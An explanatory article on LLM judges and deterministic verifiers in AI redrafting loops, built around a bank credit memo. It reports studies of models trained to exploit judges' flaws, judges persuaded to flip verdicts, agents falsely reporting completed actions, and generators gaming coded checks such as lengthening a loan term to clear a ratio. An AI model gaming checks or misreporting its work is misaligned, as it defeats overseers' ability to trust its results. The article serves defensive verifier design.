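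The researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 known kinds of empty reply at controlled rates, then trained it on mathematics against seven judges. Some judges accepted replies that contained no solution, even though they had the correct answer to compare with. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the flaw exploited first always had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that flaw in 6 of those runs, and how often the model produced each kind of reply predicted it alone in 2.

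Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a judge would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 98% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the empty replies, which ordinary accuracy tests rarely include. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw exploited in an earlier run, exploitation still occurred, slightly later and in a different way.

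All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares each reply with others to the same question, and on a hard question an accepted fake may be the only reply to earn a reward, so it has more influence on the weights. The same model without the planted habits showed no exploitation in the 300 steps of training. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw gets exploited first than of how often any flaw gets exploited in practice. Still, the rule suggests auditing a redrafting loop by sampling the generator's own drafts and having a person check the ones the judge accepts, instead of inventing exotic test cases.

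### Finer scores and gathered evidence

Wahi's attempts to rewrite a judge's rubric mostly stalled. Kwok, Li and colleagues had more success in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) by changing how the program reads the score. Before a language model writes a 4 or a 5, it assigns a probability to each possible score. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score. If it puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 for one draft, and 90% on 4 and 10% on 5 for another, both drafts get a 4. The new method uses the probability-weighted average, which is 4.4 for the first and 4.1 for the second. It also uses a 20-level scale, repeats the scoring, and splits the question into separate criteria and averages their scores.

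The researchers tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes at a computer's command line. They gave the judge pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, and measured how often the successful one scored higher:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scale (20 levels) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 repeats instead of one | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three criteria combined, against any single one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

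In one pair of attempts scored 100 times, the ordinary judge, using a five-point scale, gave both attempts the same score 88 times and preferred the correct one the other 12 times. The finer method never tied, and preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. It extracts more information but turns some harmless ties into wrong verdicts.

With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts per task by the much stronger GPT-5.5, raising the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5% without any retraining. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the judge captured a little over a third of the available gain.

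Repeated readings can't remove a judge's consistent preferences, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier best-of-n model, quality and judge error each have a variance of 1, so half of the score gain is real. If half of the error variance is noise that changes with each reading and half is a fixed preference for certain phrases, averaging sixteen readings cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.03 and raises the real share of the gain from 50% to 65%. Unlimited readings would raise it only to 67%.

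The selection tests also used attempts written without regard to the judge's score. The researchers did use the score in training, where it made learning more efficient, but always alongside a reward for actual success. They didn't test a generator that optimises against the finer score alone.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the judge looks for evidence instead of scoring a record of the work. One model breaks the work into separate claims. Another writes an acceptance contract, a list of requirements for the finished task, from the task description and the starting conditions. This model doesn't see the candidate's work, so the candidate can't narrow the goal to what it managed to do. Further models propose a check for each requirement, run it on the delivered files and review the result. Fixed code then combines the reviewed results into a verdict, and a check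 that fails to run never counts as a pass.

On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, this system picked a successful attempt 30 times, compared with 24 for the scoring method using the same underlying model. The best published version of the scoring method, which uses a different model, picked one about 28 times, so this system's advantage over it is small.

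The results inside a loop are more striking. An agent worked on each task with and without the verifier, which sent back failed checks and counterexamples, and the benchmarks' own tests decided success:

| Tasks | Without the verifier | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (12) | 8 | 11 |
| Command-line tasks (87) | 63 | 73 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities (50) | 37 | 45 |

Feedback from models can therefore improve real correctness when the models have to run checks. But the work took about ten times as long with the verifier, and Sun and colleagues didn't give the plain agent the same computing budget. Some of the gain may come from the extra effort, including the work the verified agent did when it was sent back after trying to stop early. Each task also ran only once in each condition.

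In two of its six misses, the verifier approved a failed attempt after comparing the result with data the agent had produced. Substituting a stronger model fixed several other errors, but both models approved a repaired database because its contents matched the agent's own repair. A credit judge would make the same mistake if it confirmed draft 4's EBITDA of 3.0m against the memo's own table of add-backs.

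### What could a judge commit to in a credit memo?

Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests committed rubrics and executable tests as possible extensions. A rubric alone isn't enough, as the four-draft run shows. The judge had a rubric from the start, but the rubric's questions were about memos in general. A committed rubric or test has to be about the particular borrower to be useful.

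Before opening the draft, the judge could read the application file and the bank's policy, write down the audited EBITDA, any documented add-backs, debt service, the DSCR, and whether the request meets policy, and then compare these answers with the draft's. Draft 4 gives a DSCR of 1.36 when the correct figure is 1.09, so it fails the comparison however persuasive its explanation is. This works because each item has one right answer under the bank's definitions. It also assumes that the judge reads the file correctly, so the capability threshold still applies.

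The rest of the memo is harder to judge. Suppose the judge commits to dependence on one customer as the main risk, and the draft gives the industry's falling prices instead. Both answers could be reasonable. If the judge rejects the draft for disagreeing, the loop will redraft the memo until it matches the judge's answer, and the bank is again optimising for approval.

It would be better to commit in advance to the facts that any adequate memo must address, much as the acceptance contract lists requirements without prescribing a solution. For this borrower, they might include the main customer's share of sales and the evidence for last year's relocation cost. A draft that omits one of these facts is deficient whatever its conclusion. Checking for them won't catch a draft that mentions every fact but weighs them badly. The judge could still record its own risk rating in advance, and the program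 could send large disagreements to a person instead of back to the generator. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement on a document like a credit memo.

If the judge rejects a draft and reveals the ratio it committed to, the next draft can copy that number, and the loop will end in agreement whether or not the judge was right. With a judge that is right 93% of the time, up to 7% of files could end with a shared wrong answer, even though the judge would have caught nearly all of the generator's own mistakes. A comment that asks for the invoice behind an add-back directs the generator to the file without revealing the answer.

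## Why does a deterministic verifier avoid this failure?

A judge that commits to its own DSCR before reading the memo can still misread the file or get the division wrong. Fixed code does the division exactly, and its verdict doesn't depend on how well the memo is written. The case for a deterministic verifier is very strong, but only for the property the code checks.

A deterministic verifier can check whether the memo states the DSCR that the bank's definition gives for this file. Its code computes the ratio from the file and compares it with the memo's figure. The memo's explanations don't enter the comparison, so rewording them can't change the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about software tests: "no amount of eloquent reasoning changes the verdict". If the rule is correct and the file is accurate, the code's false-positive rate on this property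 is zero, so a memo can pass only by stating the right ratio.

### Retries against an exact check

Suppose an exact check covers everything that makes a memo correct and accepts every correct memo. The chance that the loop accepts a correct memo within N tries is then 1 − (1 − q)^N, and the chance that it accepts a wrong one is zero for any N. The table compares this check with the earlier judge, whose TPR was 0.9 and whose FPR was 0.3:

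| File | Tries allowed | Verifier | Correct memo accepted | Wrong memo accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6 | 5 | LLM judge | 81% | 18% | 0.5% |
| q = 0.6 | 5 | Exact check | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| q = 0.1 | 10 | LLM judge | 25% | 74% | 1% |
| q = 0.1 | 10 | Exact check | 65% | 0% | 35% |

On the hard file, the loop produces a correct memo more often with the exact check than with the judge, because the exact check never lets a wrong memo end the loop early. A third of the runs end with no memo accepted, and a person can take over those files.

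Even a small false-positive rate weakens this result. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the chance of a false acceptance compounds over attempts. If a check passes 1% of wrong memos at random and the generator always gets a particular file wrong, the loop will accept a wrong memo within ten tries about 10% of the time.

A low average error rate also offers little protection once the generator adapts. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier can be reliable on isolated queries and still accumulate false acceptances when a generator responds to its past verdicts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, called soundness, which bounds the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever strategy the party defending it uses. An exact recomputation meets that standard with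 a bound of zero. A judge's comments can raise its FPR, but no wrong ratio passes the recomputation, however much feedback the generator gets. (This is also why the gap barely moved in Zhou's control, which rewarded exact matches with the answer key.)

### Repeatable judges can still be persuaded

Repeatability alone doesn't ensure any of this. A program that accepts any memo containing the phrase "within risk appetite" is repeatable, but it would pass draft 3.

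LLM judges can be repeatable too. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models each compared 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the comparisons with the answers in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of each model's 100 verdicts.

Designers often set a judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts repeatable, but this only partly works. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran the same comparisons many times with two small OpenAI models. At the default temperature, about 14% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Temperature zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

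A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be persuaded to change them. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine frontier models on tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic, taking each first verdict at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Trivial changes, such as repeating the question or adding a random string to the prompt, altered 2–9% of verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25–71%, and another model arguing against the verdict altered 62–91%. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable under trivial changes, which altered 2% of its verdicts, but sustained pressure altered 44%. Where the right answer was known, verdicts that changed under pressure mostly went from right to wrong.

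The rates would be lower in an ordinary loop, because the researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure and raised the objections after the verdict in the same conversation, whereas a redrafting loop submits a new draft. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) is closer to redrafting. Making one candidate answer sound more assertive shifted the judges' outcomes towards it by about 4 to 11 percentage points in the baseline setup.

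### What the check has to get right

Persuasive writing does not change a deterministic verifier's result, because the verifier does not use the draft's wording. The designer has to ensure this, and also that the verifier's inputs and rule are sound, or its results will not be reliable.

Bhardwaj and colleagues let the verifier read the finished work but never the agent's account of it, and they keep the verifier's code where the agent can't edit it. A validation step that reads the agent's summary doesn't qualify as this kind of verifier, even if it is ordinary code, because the agent can influence the verdict by describing its work well.

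The inputs need similar protection. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies, such as an airline's rule that passengers can't modify basic economy tickets, into code that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The code keeps a store of facts drawn only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages. If the agent claims that the user approved a transfer, that claim never enters the store. A bank would have to be stricter, because the borrower is a kind of user with an interest in the outcome. Each number should come from an attested field, meaning a data field written by a source that the agent can't alter. For earnings, that source should be the auditor.

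The rule also has to be right, and people sometimes ask a language model to write it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a system with model-built checkers for mathematical claims, and acknowledges that this moves the dependence on a model instead of removing it. An LLM judge can err at every evaluation, but a checker's errors are set when the model writes it, so people can audit the checker once. Human reviewers agreed with 97.7% of the 177 decisions they examined. That agreement is high but still leaves room for error, and a loop can hit the same mistake in the code repeatedly.

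Correct arithmetic can also rest on wrong assumptions. According to CFA Institute, tools for verifying private credit valuations make a calculation reproducible but don't show that its assumptions are correct. It recommends assessing the integrity of the data before verifying any computation.

### A verifier for the manufacturer's loan

Proskauer's *Private Credit Deep Dives* (2025) reports that borrowers and their owners in the European mid-market have been trying to maximise add-backs to inflate earnings. The bank's rule on add-backs guards against this, so the code below accepts an add-back only when the bank holds a document for it and the amounts match.

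The bank keeps the audited accounts, the loan request and a register of supporting documents where the generator can read but not change them. A document enters the register only after a bank officer has accepted it as evidence of a one-off cost. The memo has separate fields for the add-backs, the DSCR and the recommendation, which must be "approve", "decline" or "escalate".

```
verify(memo, file, policy):

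    if the accounts, request, register or policy can't be read:
        return ERROR                    # a person must fix the file

    problems = empty list
    earnings = file.audited_ebitda

    for each add_back in memo.add_backs:
        document = look up add_back.document_id in file.register
        if there is no such document:
            add "no document for this add-back" to problems
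        else if document.amount is not add_back.amount:
            add "amount differs from the document" to problems
        else:
            earnings = earnings + document.amount

    debt_service = file.loan / file.years + file.loan * file.rate
    dscr = earnings / debt_service

    if memo.dscr is not dscr rounded to two decimals:
        add "the DSCR should be " + dscr to problems

    if memo.recommendation is "approve" and dscr < policy.minimum:
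        add "the DSCR is too low to approve" to problems

    if problems is empty: return ACCEPT
    else: return REJECT, problems
```

The code compares the unrounded ratio with the minimum, because a ratio of 1.246 would otherwise round up to 1.25 and pass. A production version also counts each document only once, so that a memo can't count the same invoice twice. A memo may recommend declining a loan that meets the minimum, since the bank may have other reasons to decline.

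The ERROR verdict follows Bhardwaj and colleagues' distinction between bad work and a broken check. If the accounts are unreadable, the verifier can't check the memo, and redrafting won't help. But a missing invoice means the add-back has no support, so the memo fails. A program that treated the missing invoice as a technical fault and skipped the check would let draft 4 through.

### The four drafts again

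Draft 1 passes the verifier because it gives a DSCR of 1.09 and recommends declining. The judge rejected that draft for its thin discussion of mitigants, but the verifier doesn't check the discussion. Draft 2 would also pass, because its new paragraphs don't change the figures or the recommendation.

The verifier rejects draft 3 because the draft recommends approval at 1.09. Calling the loan "within risk appetite" does not change any of the fields in the calculation.

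Draft 4 includes add-backs of 0.35m and 0.25m, but the register has no document for either. The code therefore leaves earnings at 2.4m and calculates a DSCR of 1.09, which doesn't match the memo's 1.36 and is too low for an approval. The generator gets back four problems that more explanation wouldn't fix: two unsupported add-backs, a wrong ratio and a recommendation that policy doesn't allow.

The generator can now recommend declining the loan or escalate the case to someone with the authority to make an exception. The bank and the borrower can also openly change the request, for instance to the 6.98m that the company's earnings would support. The generator can't make that change by writing a smaller figure in the memo, because the code reads the amount from the loan request. If the company produces evidence that the 0.35m relocation was a one-off cost, and the bank's officer accepts it,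 the loan narrowly passes for a reason the policy allows.

A bank could keep its LLM judge and accept a memo only if both the judge and the code approve it. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with an LLM judge added to coded checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge this way can't increase false acceptances, however bad the judge is, but it can increase false rejections. In the four-draft run, the judge would reject drafts 1 and 2 and the code would reject drafts 3 and 4, so the loop would end without accepting any draft, even though two were correct.

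### How much does the feedback matter?

An error message such as "no document for this add-back" seems far more useful than a request for more depth. Spotify reports that extracting only the relevant error messages for its agents had a large effect. However, an older experiment suggests that a sound verdict matters more than a detailed message.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve puzzles in a loop of up to 15 rounds. In one arrangement GPT-4 also acted as the verifier, and in others a program checked the answers exactly. The puzzles were making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that no two connected points match, and planning how to rearrange blocks, with a second version that disguised the block puzzle's vocabulary. The table shows the percentage solved out of 100 puzzles of each kind:

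| Puzzle | Single attempt | GPT-4 as verifier | Exact check, says only "wrong" | Exact check, names first error | Exact check, 15 tries with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

With an exact check, the loop failed only when it ran out of rounds. Telling the model what the error was made little difference on three of the puzzles, but it improved results on the ordinary block puzzle by 27 points. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, though this understates that improvement. Newer models may also use error messages better than GPT-4 did.

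GPT-4 failed as a verifier more because it rejected correct answers than because of Goodhart's law. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct plans for the disguised blocks, so the loop kept replacing right answers with worse ones. A deterministic verifier avoids this failure too, provided that its rule recognises every correct answer.

### Checking financial answers against filings

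In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for the numerical answers that AI agents give about company accounts. They first had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from a public dataset by their earliest cause, without human validation. In 145 cases (76%), the evidence was missing, wrong or didn't support the answer. Another 32 (17%) used a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only two contained an error of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. A verifier that only repeated an agent's calculation would therefore have caught few of these errors. Draft 4 would also pass such a check, because 3.0 divided by 2.2 is 1.36.

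FinVerify combines a language model with fixed code. The model reads the question, the evidence and the agent's work, and extracts each number with its period, unit and a supporting quotation. The code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence. Fixed rules then select the applicable checks on dates, sources, comparability, accounting relationships and definitions. The system accepts an answer only if it passes every selected check, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and abstains if it lacks the evidence to decide. The model can still attach the wrong period to a genuine quotation, and Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often that affected the result.

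In one example, the candidate answer for Texas Instruments' total current assets was 8,946 million dollars. The language model inside FinVerify reconstructed the same total from four items in the filing, but both figures left out inventory. The company's filed formula included inventory of 4,804 million as a fifth item and gave 13,750 million, so the code rejected the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced both the answer and the reconstruction, so it made the same mistake twice, and only a formula from outside the model revealed the error.

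Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge on fixed sets of answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and accuracy is the share of accept-or-reject decisions that were right. Responses with no usable number are counted as abstentions but not as wrong answers.

| Answers about | Verifier | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Accuracy | Abstentions |
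|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotals in US filings (XBRLFiling) | FinVerify | 484 of 501 | 1 of 96 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 4 |
| | LLM judge | 254 of 501 | 4 of 96 | 98.4% | 58.0% | 3 |
| Multi-step analyses (Agent Finance Reasoning) | FinVerify | 69 of 167 | 21 of 190 | 76.7% | 70.3% | 67 |
| | LLM judge | 155 of 167 | 120 of 190 | 56.4% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Passages from filings (FinanceBench-67) | FinVerify | 29 of 45 | 4 of 22 | 87.9% | 80.0% | 17 |
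| | LLM judge | 23 of 45 | 10 of 22 | 69.7% | 52.2% | 0 |
| A passage and a table (FinQA) | FinVerify | 397 of 483 | 49 of 93 | 89.0% | 81.6% | 83 |
| | LLM judge | 150 of 483 | 26 of 93 | 85.2% | 37.7% | 24 |
| A passage and a table (TAT-QA) | FinVerify | 501 of 541 | 43 of 54 | 92.1% | 90.0% | 39 |
| | LLM judge | 203 of 541 | 15 of 54 | 93.1% | 40.7% | 5 |

The filing subtotals come closest to the ideal case, since the code could nearly always recompute them from the company's filed figures and formulas. FinVerify's TPR/FPR ratio there is about 93, against 12 for the judge. On the last two sets, FinVerify had only a passage and a table to work from, and it accepted more wrong answers than the judge did, though the judge also rejected over 60% of the correct ones. So fixed code achieved a near-zero false-positive rate only when it had an authoritative record to check against.

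The comparison favours FinVerify in some ways. The judge couldn't see the underlying filing tables for the multi-step analyses or the full filings for the first and third sets. Guan and colleagues derived FinVerify's checks from the same 190 wrong answers that appear in the multi-step set. On that set, FinVerify rejected 65 correct answers and the judge rejected 12, so FinVerify would create a lot of work for human reviewers. Both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and no generator redrafted its answers against either.

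### Coded checks and human verdicts

A rule can also contain bugs. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much those bugs matter in *OpenComputer*. They created 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with code that inspects the files and settings an agent leaves behind. On 120 completed attempts, the coded checks matched the human verdict 113 times and an LLM judge matched it 95 times. The gap was smaller on the individual requirements within each task, where the coded checks matched the human verdict 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%.

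The judge worked from the agent's record and screenshots, which can hide small errors. In one spreadsheet task, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell instead of one word in each of two adjacent cells. The result looked almost right on screen, but code that read the cells could detect the mistake. As with FinVerify, some of the advantage came from reading better evidence.

The checks were less accurate at first. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple trial tasks, compared the code's verdicts with an LLM's, and traced 76 disagreements to errors in the code. An automated repair process fixed 68 of them. On the 120 attempts, this raised the code's agreement with people from about 85% to 94%. Before the repairs, the code was only about six points ahead of the judge. In one photo application, the code looked for tags in the wrong database and failed four requirements that the agent had met.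 The researchers found the bug because the LLM judge got all four right.

The 120 attempts also came from tasks suited to checking by code. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because at least one requirement in each needed a visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connected the intended boxes.

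## How can a deterministic verifier be satisfied without meeting the goal?

The bank's verifier has a false-positive rate of zero when it checks whether the memo states the DSCR that the file implies. But the bank wants to lend to companies that will repay, and no code computes that. A memo can't persuade fixed code, but what the code checks still differs from what the bank wants, and that difference is enough for Goodhart's law to apply. Persuasion played no part in the central-bank example either. The measure was a count of money, and it still stopped tracking spending once the central bank tried to control it.

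A wrong memo can pass a coded check because the rule covers only part of the goal, the agent wrote the inputs, a language model misread them, the code contains a bug, or the agent can change the code. An incomplete rule is probably the hardest to notice, since the check can pass a wrong memo even when every fact is true and the code is correct.

### The same company with a seven-year loan

The manufacturer's loan fails policy at a DSCR of 1.09. Suppose the bank lets the generator propose different terms, as a human analyst might, and the borrower agrees to repay over seven years instead of five. A bank officer amends the loan request, so the new term is in the file and the memo contains nothing false:

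first-year debt service = 8.0 / 7 + 0.6 = 1.74m

DSCR = 2.4 / 1.74 = 1.38

The memo states a DSCR of 1.38, recommends approval and passes, although earnings haven't changed. Seven years is the shortest whole-year term that works, because a six-year loan gives 1.24. A loop that receives the message "the DSCR is too low to approve" could find the seven-year term within a couple of tries.

| At 7.5% interest | Five years | Seven years |
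|---|---|---|
| First-year debt service | 2.20m | 1.74m |
| DSCR | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Fall in earnings that would bring the DSCR to 1 | 8% | 27% |
| Total interest over the loan | 1.8m | 2.4m |
| Principal still owed after five years | none | 2.29m |

This can be a sound way to structure the loan. The smaller payments give the company a real cushion against a bad year. If the loan pays for a machine that will run for ten years or more, and the company can expect its earnings to last, seven years is a reasonable repayment term.

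But suppose that half of the company's earnings come from a contract that ends after five years. In year six, EBITDA falls to 1.2m while the company owes 1.31m in principal and interest, so the DSCR is 0.91 and the bank still has 2.29m to collect. On the original terms, the company would have finished paying by then, because 2.4m covers the payments in all five years (narrowly in the first, and before tax). The policy therefore rejects the five-year loan, which the company could probably repay, and accepts the seven-year loan, which it probably couldn't. If the generator proposed seven years only because that term clears 1.25, it has gamed the check, even if it cites flexibility as the reason in the memo.

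The verifier must return the same verdict in both cases because the inputs it reads (the audited earnings, the amount, the term and the rate) are identical. This is a causal Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Among ordinary applications, a high DSCR tends to indicate strong earnings, but raising it by lengthening the loan's term doesn't strengthen the earnings.

The bank could add a rule that the loan's term must not outlast the main contract or the machine. That would catch the bad version of this loan if the dates came from attested fields. But it would also create a new number to manipulate. If the borrower supplied the machine's expected life, for example, the bank should expect some borrowers to overstate it to pass the check.

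Other gaps of this kind are easy to find. If the code took first-year payments from an agreed schedule, a one-year holiday on principal repayments would reduce debt service to 0.6m and raise the DSCR to 4.0.

### A cut-off in US mortgage lending

American mortgage lenders worked around a numerical cut-off long before language-model loops existed. A FICO score summarises a person's credit record in one number, with higher scores for better records. During the housing boom, lenders sold about two-thirds of new mortgage volume to be bundled into securities (securitization).

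Loan buyers followed a rule of thumb: they took loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620 much more readily than loans to borrowers below it. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) found that, in a set of securitized subprime loans, those just above 620 defaulted at a higher rate than those just below. A better score should mean fewer defaults, so something else must have changed at the cut-off. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan easily. The effect appeared only where "soft" information mattered, meaning facts about a borrower that are hard to reduce to a number.

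This can reverse the expected pattern. In an invented example, 100 applicants fall on each side of the cut-off, and 12 in each group would default. If the lender approves everyone above the cut-off, 12% of those loans default. If it looks closely at everyone below and turns away half of the future defaulters, it makes 94 loans, of which 6 (6.4%) default.

In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute the explanation. They traced the cut-offs to underwriting guidelines written for lenders, not for the firms that securitize the loans. They also found that lenders changed their screening at the cut-offs even where the chance of selling the loan didn't change. If so, the jump in defaults can't be used to measure how securitization affected lending standards. The original researchers replied that this evidence improperly pooled loans sold to private buyers with loans sold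 to government-sponsored firms. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) later reported that securitization did affect how lenders screened subprime loans with little documentation, and that the screening changed on features the lenders did not report.

For a bank with a coded check, it doesn't matter much which account is right. In both, the score was computed correctly and nobody had to falsify it, but lenders examined borrowers differently on either side of a cutoff and did less of the work that the score couldn't replace.

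That problem differs slightly from a generator gaming a rule, and a bank could easily have both. A credit officer who knows the verifier accepted a memo may read the rest of it less closely. If the bank later fits a model of defaults to its recorded figures, the model won't reflect the change, because the figures look the same as before.

### Programs that pass their tests

Software tests provide the best measurements of an incomplete rule. A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it includes. One program that Stroebl and colleagues examined was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It did, but cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted a list of number words and silently dropped the duplicates.

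For a small Llama model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that the standard tests accepted about a quarter of wrong programs. That is close to the 30% assumed for the bank's hypothetical LLM judge, even though eloquent writing can't affect a test's result. They also estimated that 58% of the tasks were easy for this model, which solved them 87% of the time, and that it solved the remaining hard tasks 13% of the time. Those figures imply that 84% of the programs that pass on the first try are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. So even with a deterministic verifier, programs that pass on later tries are less likely to be correct, as in the bank's mix of easy and hard files.

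The researchers had also asked for particular naming styles, comments and line lengths, which the tests didn't check. Wrong programs that passed the tests followed these instructions less often than correct programs did.

Across 17 models on one benchmark, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose steeply with stronger generators, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes are probably subtler, so the tests catch a smaller share of them. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found more wrong programs among a weak model's passes than among a strong model's. Suppose, hypothetically, that a weak model is right 5% of the time and a strong one 90%. With Iyengar's rates, 22% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against about 3% of the strong model's.

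Iyengar found a similar effect in reward models, which return a score. Resetting the pass mark for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed the effect. A pass/fail test has no pass mark to reset, so a bank that upgrades its generator may have to write new checks, because the remaining errors will be ones the old checks weren't built to find.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) looks at the same problem in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that a practical verifier had passed, and the share of false passes was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. LLM judges that rechecked the same answers underestimated the verifier's errors, so they would be a poor way to audit it. By contrast, Iyengar reports that the public tests for a set of programming-contest problems rarely accepted a wrong program.

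More checks don't necessarily help if each covers only one step. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) built an agent whose work passes through coded checks they call gates. They warn that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness", since a gate passes any error its rule doesn't test for.

In one run, the agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator in English service. The only clue was that the father had explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then named the wrong navigator, Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which led it to James Cook. Every intermediate result passed its gates because each was non-empty, of the right type, free of tool errors and present in a retrieved passage. The agent then searched until its budget ran out, without giving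 a final answer.

The error arose between steps, when one step returned a person and the next treated it as a region. Afoud and Wu suggest adding a gate that compares these types, which would have stopped the run without calling a model. The study is a small pilot of 47 runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, so it illustrates the problem better than it measures it. A credit memo could fail the same way if it took EBITDA from the parent company's accounts and debt service from a subsidiary's. Each figure would match a document in the file, but the ratio between them would be meaningless.

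### Who supplies the inputs?

The bank's verifier reads earnings from the audited accounts, so the agent can't substitute its own figure of 3.0m in draft 4. A designer can remove that protection without noticing, for instance by having the agent enter the earnings in a form and having the verifier read the form instead of the accounts.

An agent's account of its work can differ from what it did. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI telephone agents, simulated 4,200 calls to an electricity company's billing line, with another voice model playing the customer. The simulated customer declared its goal met on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54%) failed verification. The customer could hear the agent say that it had recorded a payment, but only the verifier could check the log of what the agent had done. A coded check that reads only the agent's report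 can't detect a false report this way either.

The code's inputs can also come from a language model. Loan files contain scanned accounts, letters and presentations, and a bank may well use a model to extract the numbers. Suppose the borrower's presentation gives "normalised EBITDA" of 3.0m, the audited accounts give 2.4m, and the model wrongly extracts 3.0m. The code then calculates correctly from the wrong figure. Persuasion can affect the result again, because a document's wording can influence which figure the model picks. If the generator writes anything that the extracting model reads, the loop can search for wording that leads the model to pick a figure that passes the check.

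Retries make this worse. If the model picks an inflated figure 2% of the time, and the program repeats the extraction in each round with independent errors, the chance of at least one inflated figure in ten rounds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The bank can avoid most of that risk by extracting the figures once, before drafting starts, from documents the generator can't write to. The chance of an inflated figure then stays at 2% however many rounds the loop runs, and a person can check the figures before they are used.

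### Bugs in the check

Even if the bank's rule is right, the code that checks it may be wrong. Meyer and colleagues compared a coded verifier with two GPT-5.6 models on 744 specific questions about 97 completed calls, such as whether the agent had stated a certain amount before taking a payment. One model agreed with the code on 99.1% of the checks and the other on 98.9%. When the researchers reviewed the 15 disagreements, they found that the LLM was right in 7 and the code in 8.

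All of the code's errors came from interpreting speech. For example, its patterns confused a postal code with a quantity, and a number of payments with a number of months. The models' errors included overlooking evidence and returning a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had quoted. On the 282 checks that didn't require interpreting speech, the review found no errors by the code. That suggests code is reliable on structured records and regular expressions are a bad way to read conversation.

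So an LLM isn't always the worse verifier, which complicates the case for code. It probably helped that the models had narrow questions, with the value, the tolerance and the part of the call to look at all specified. An earlier version gave the LLM requirements written as prose, and it agreed with the code on 76 of 88 calls, compared with 85 for the specific questions. (The evidence shown to the LLM also changed between versions, so the wording may not deserve all the credit.)

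The 99% figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, so the review wouldn't have found a mistake that the code and the model both made. All the researchers work for Veris AI, the company that built the simulation platform. The comparison included no agents that redrafted their work until the LLM accepted it, so the result doesn't show how reliable the LLM would be as a loop's verifier.

The same benchmark has a deliberately loose rule. Before an agent can open an account, code compares the caller's name with the one on file by approximate sound, which allows for spelling mistakes in the transcript. The rule can accept a different name that sounds similar, but it rejects "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters must match. Across all attempts, 336 passing calls, about 29% of the passes, depended on this match. The caller also had to give an account number and another detail, so these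 aren't necessarily false passes, but they don't show that the agent heard the name correctly.

Tests written to expose weaknesses in other tests can have bugs too. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 tasks from one extended suite because, on those tasks, it rejected every program that had passed the standard tests, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a comparison function that failed on very large numbers.

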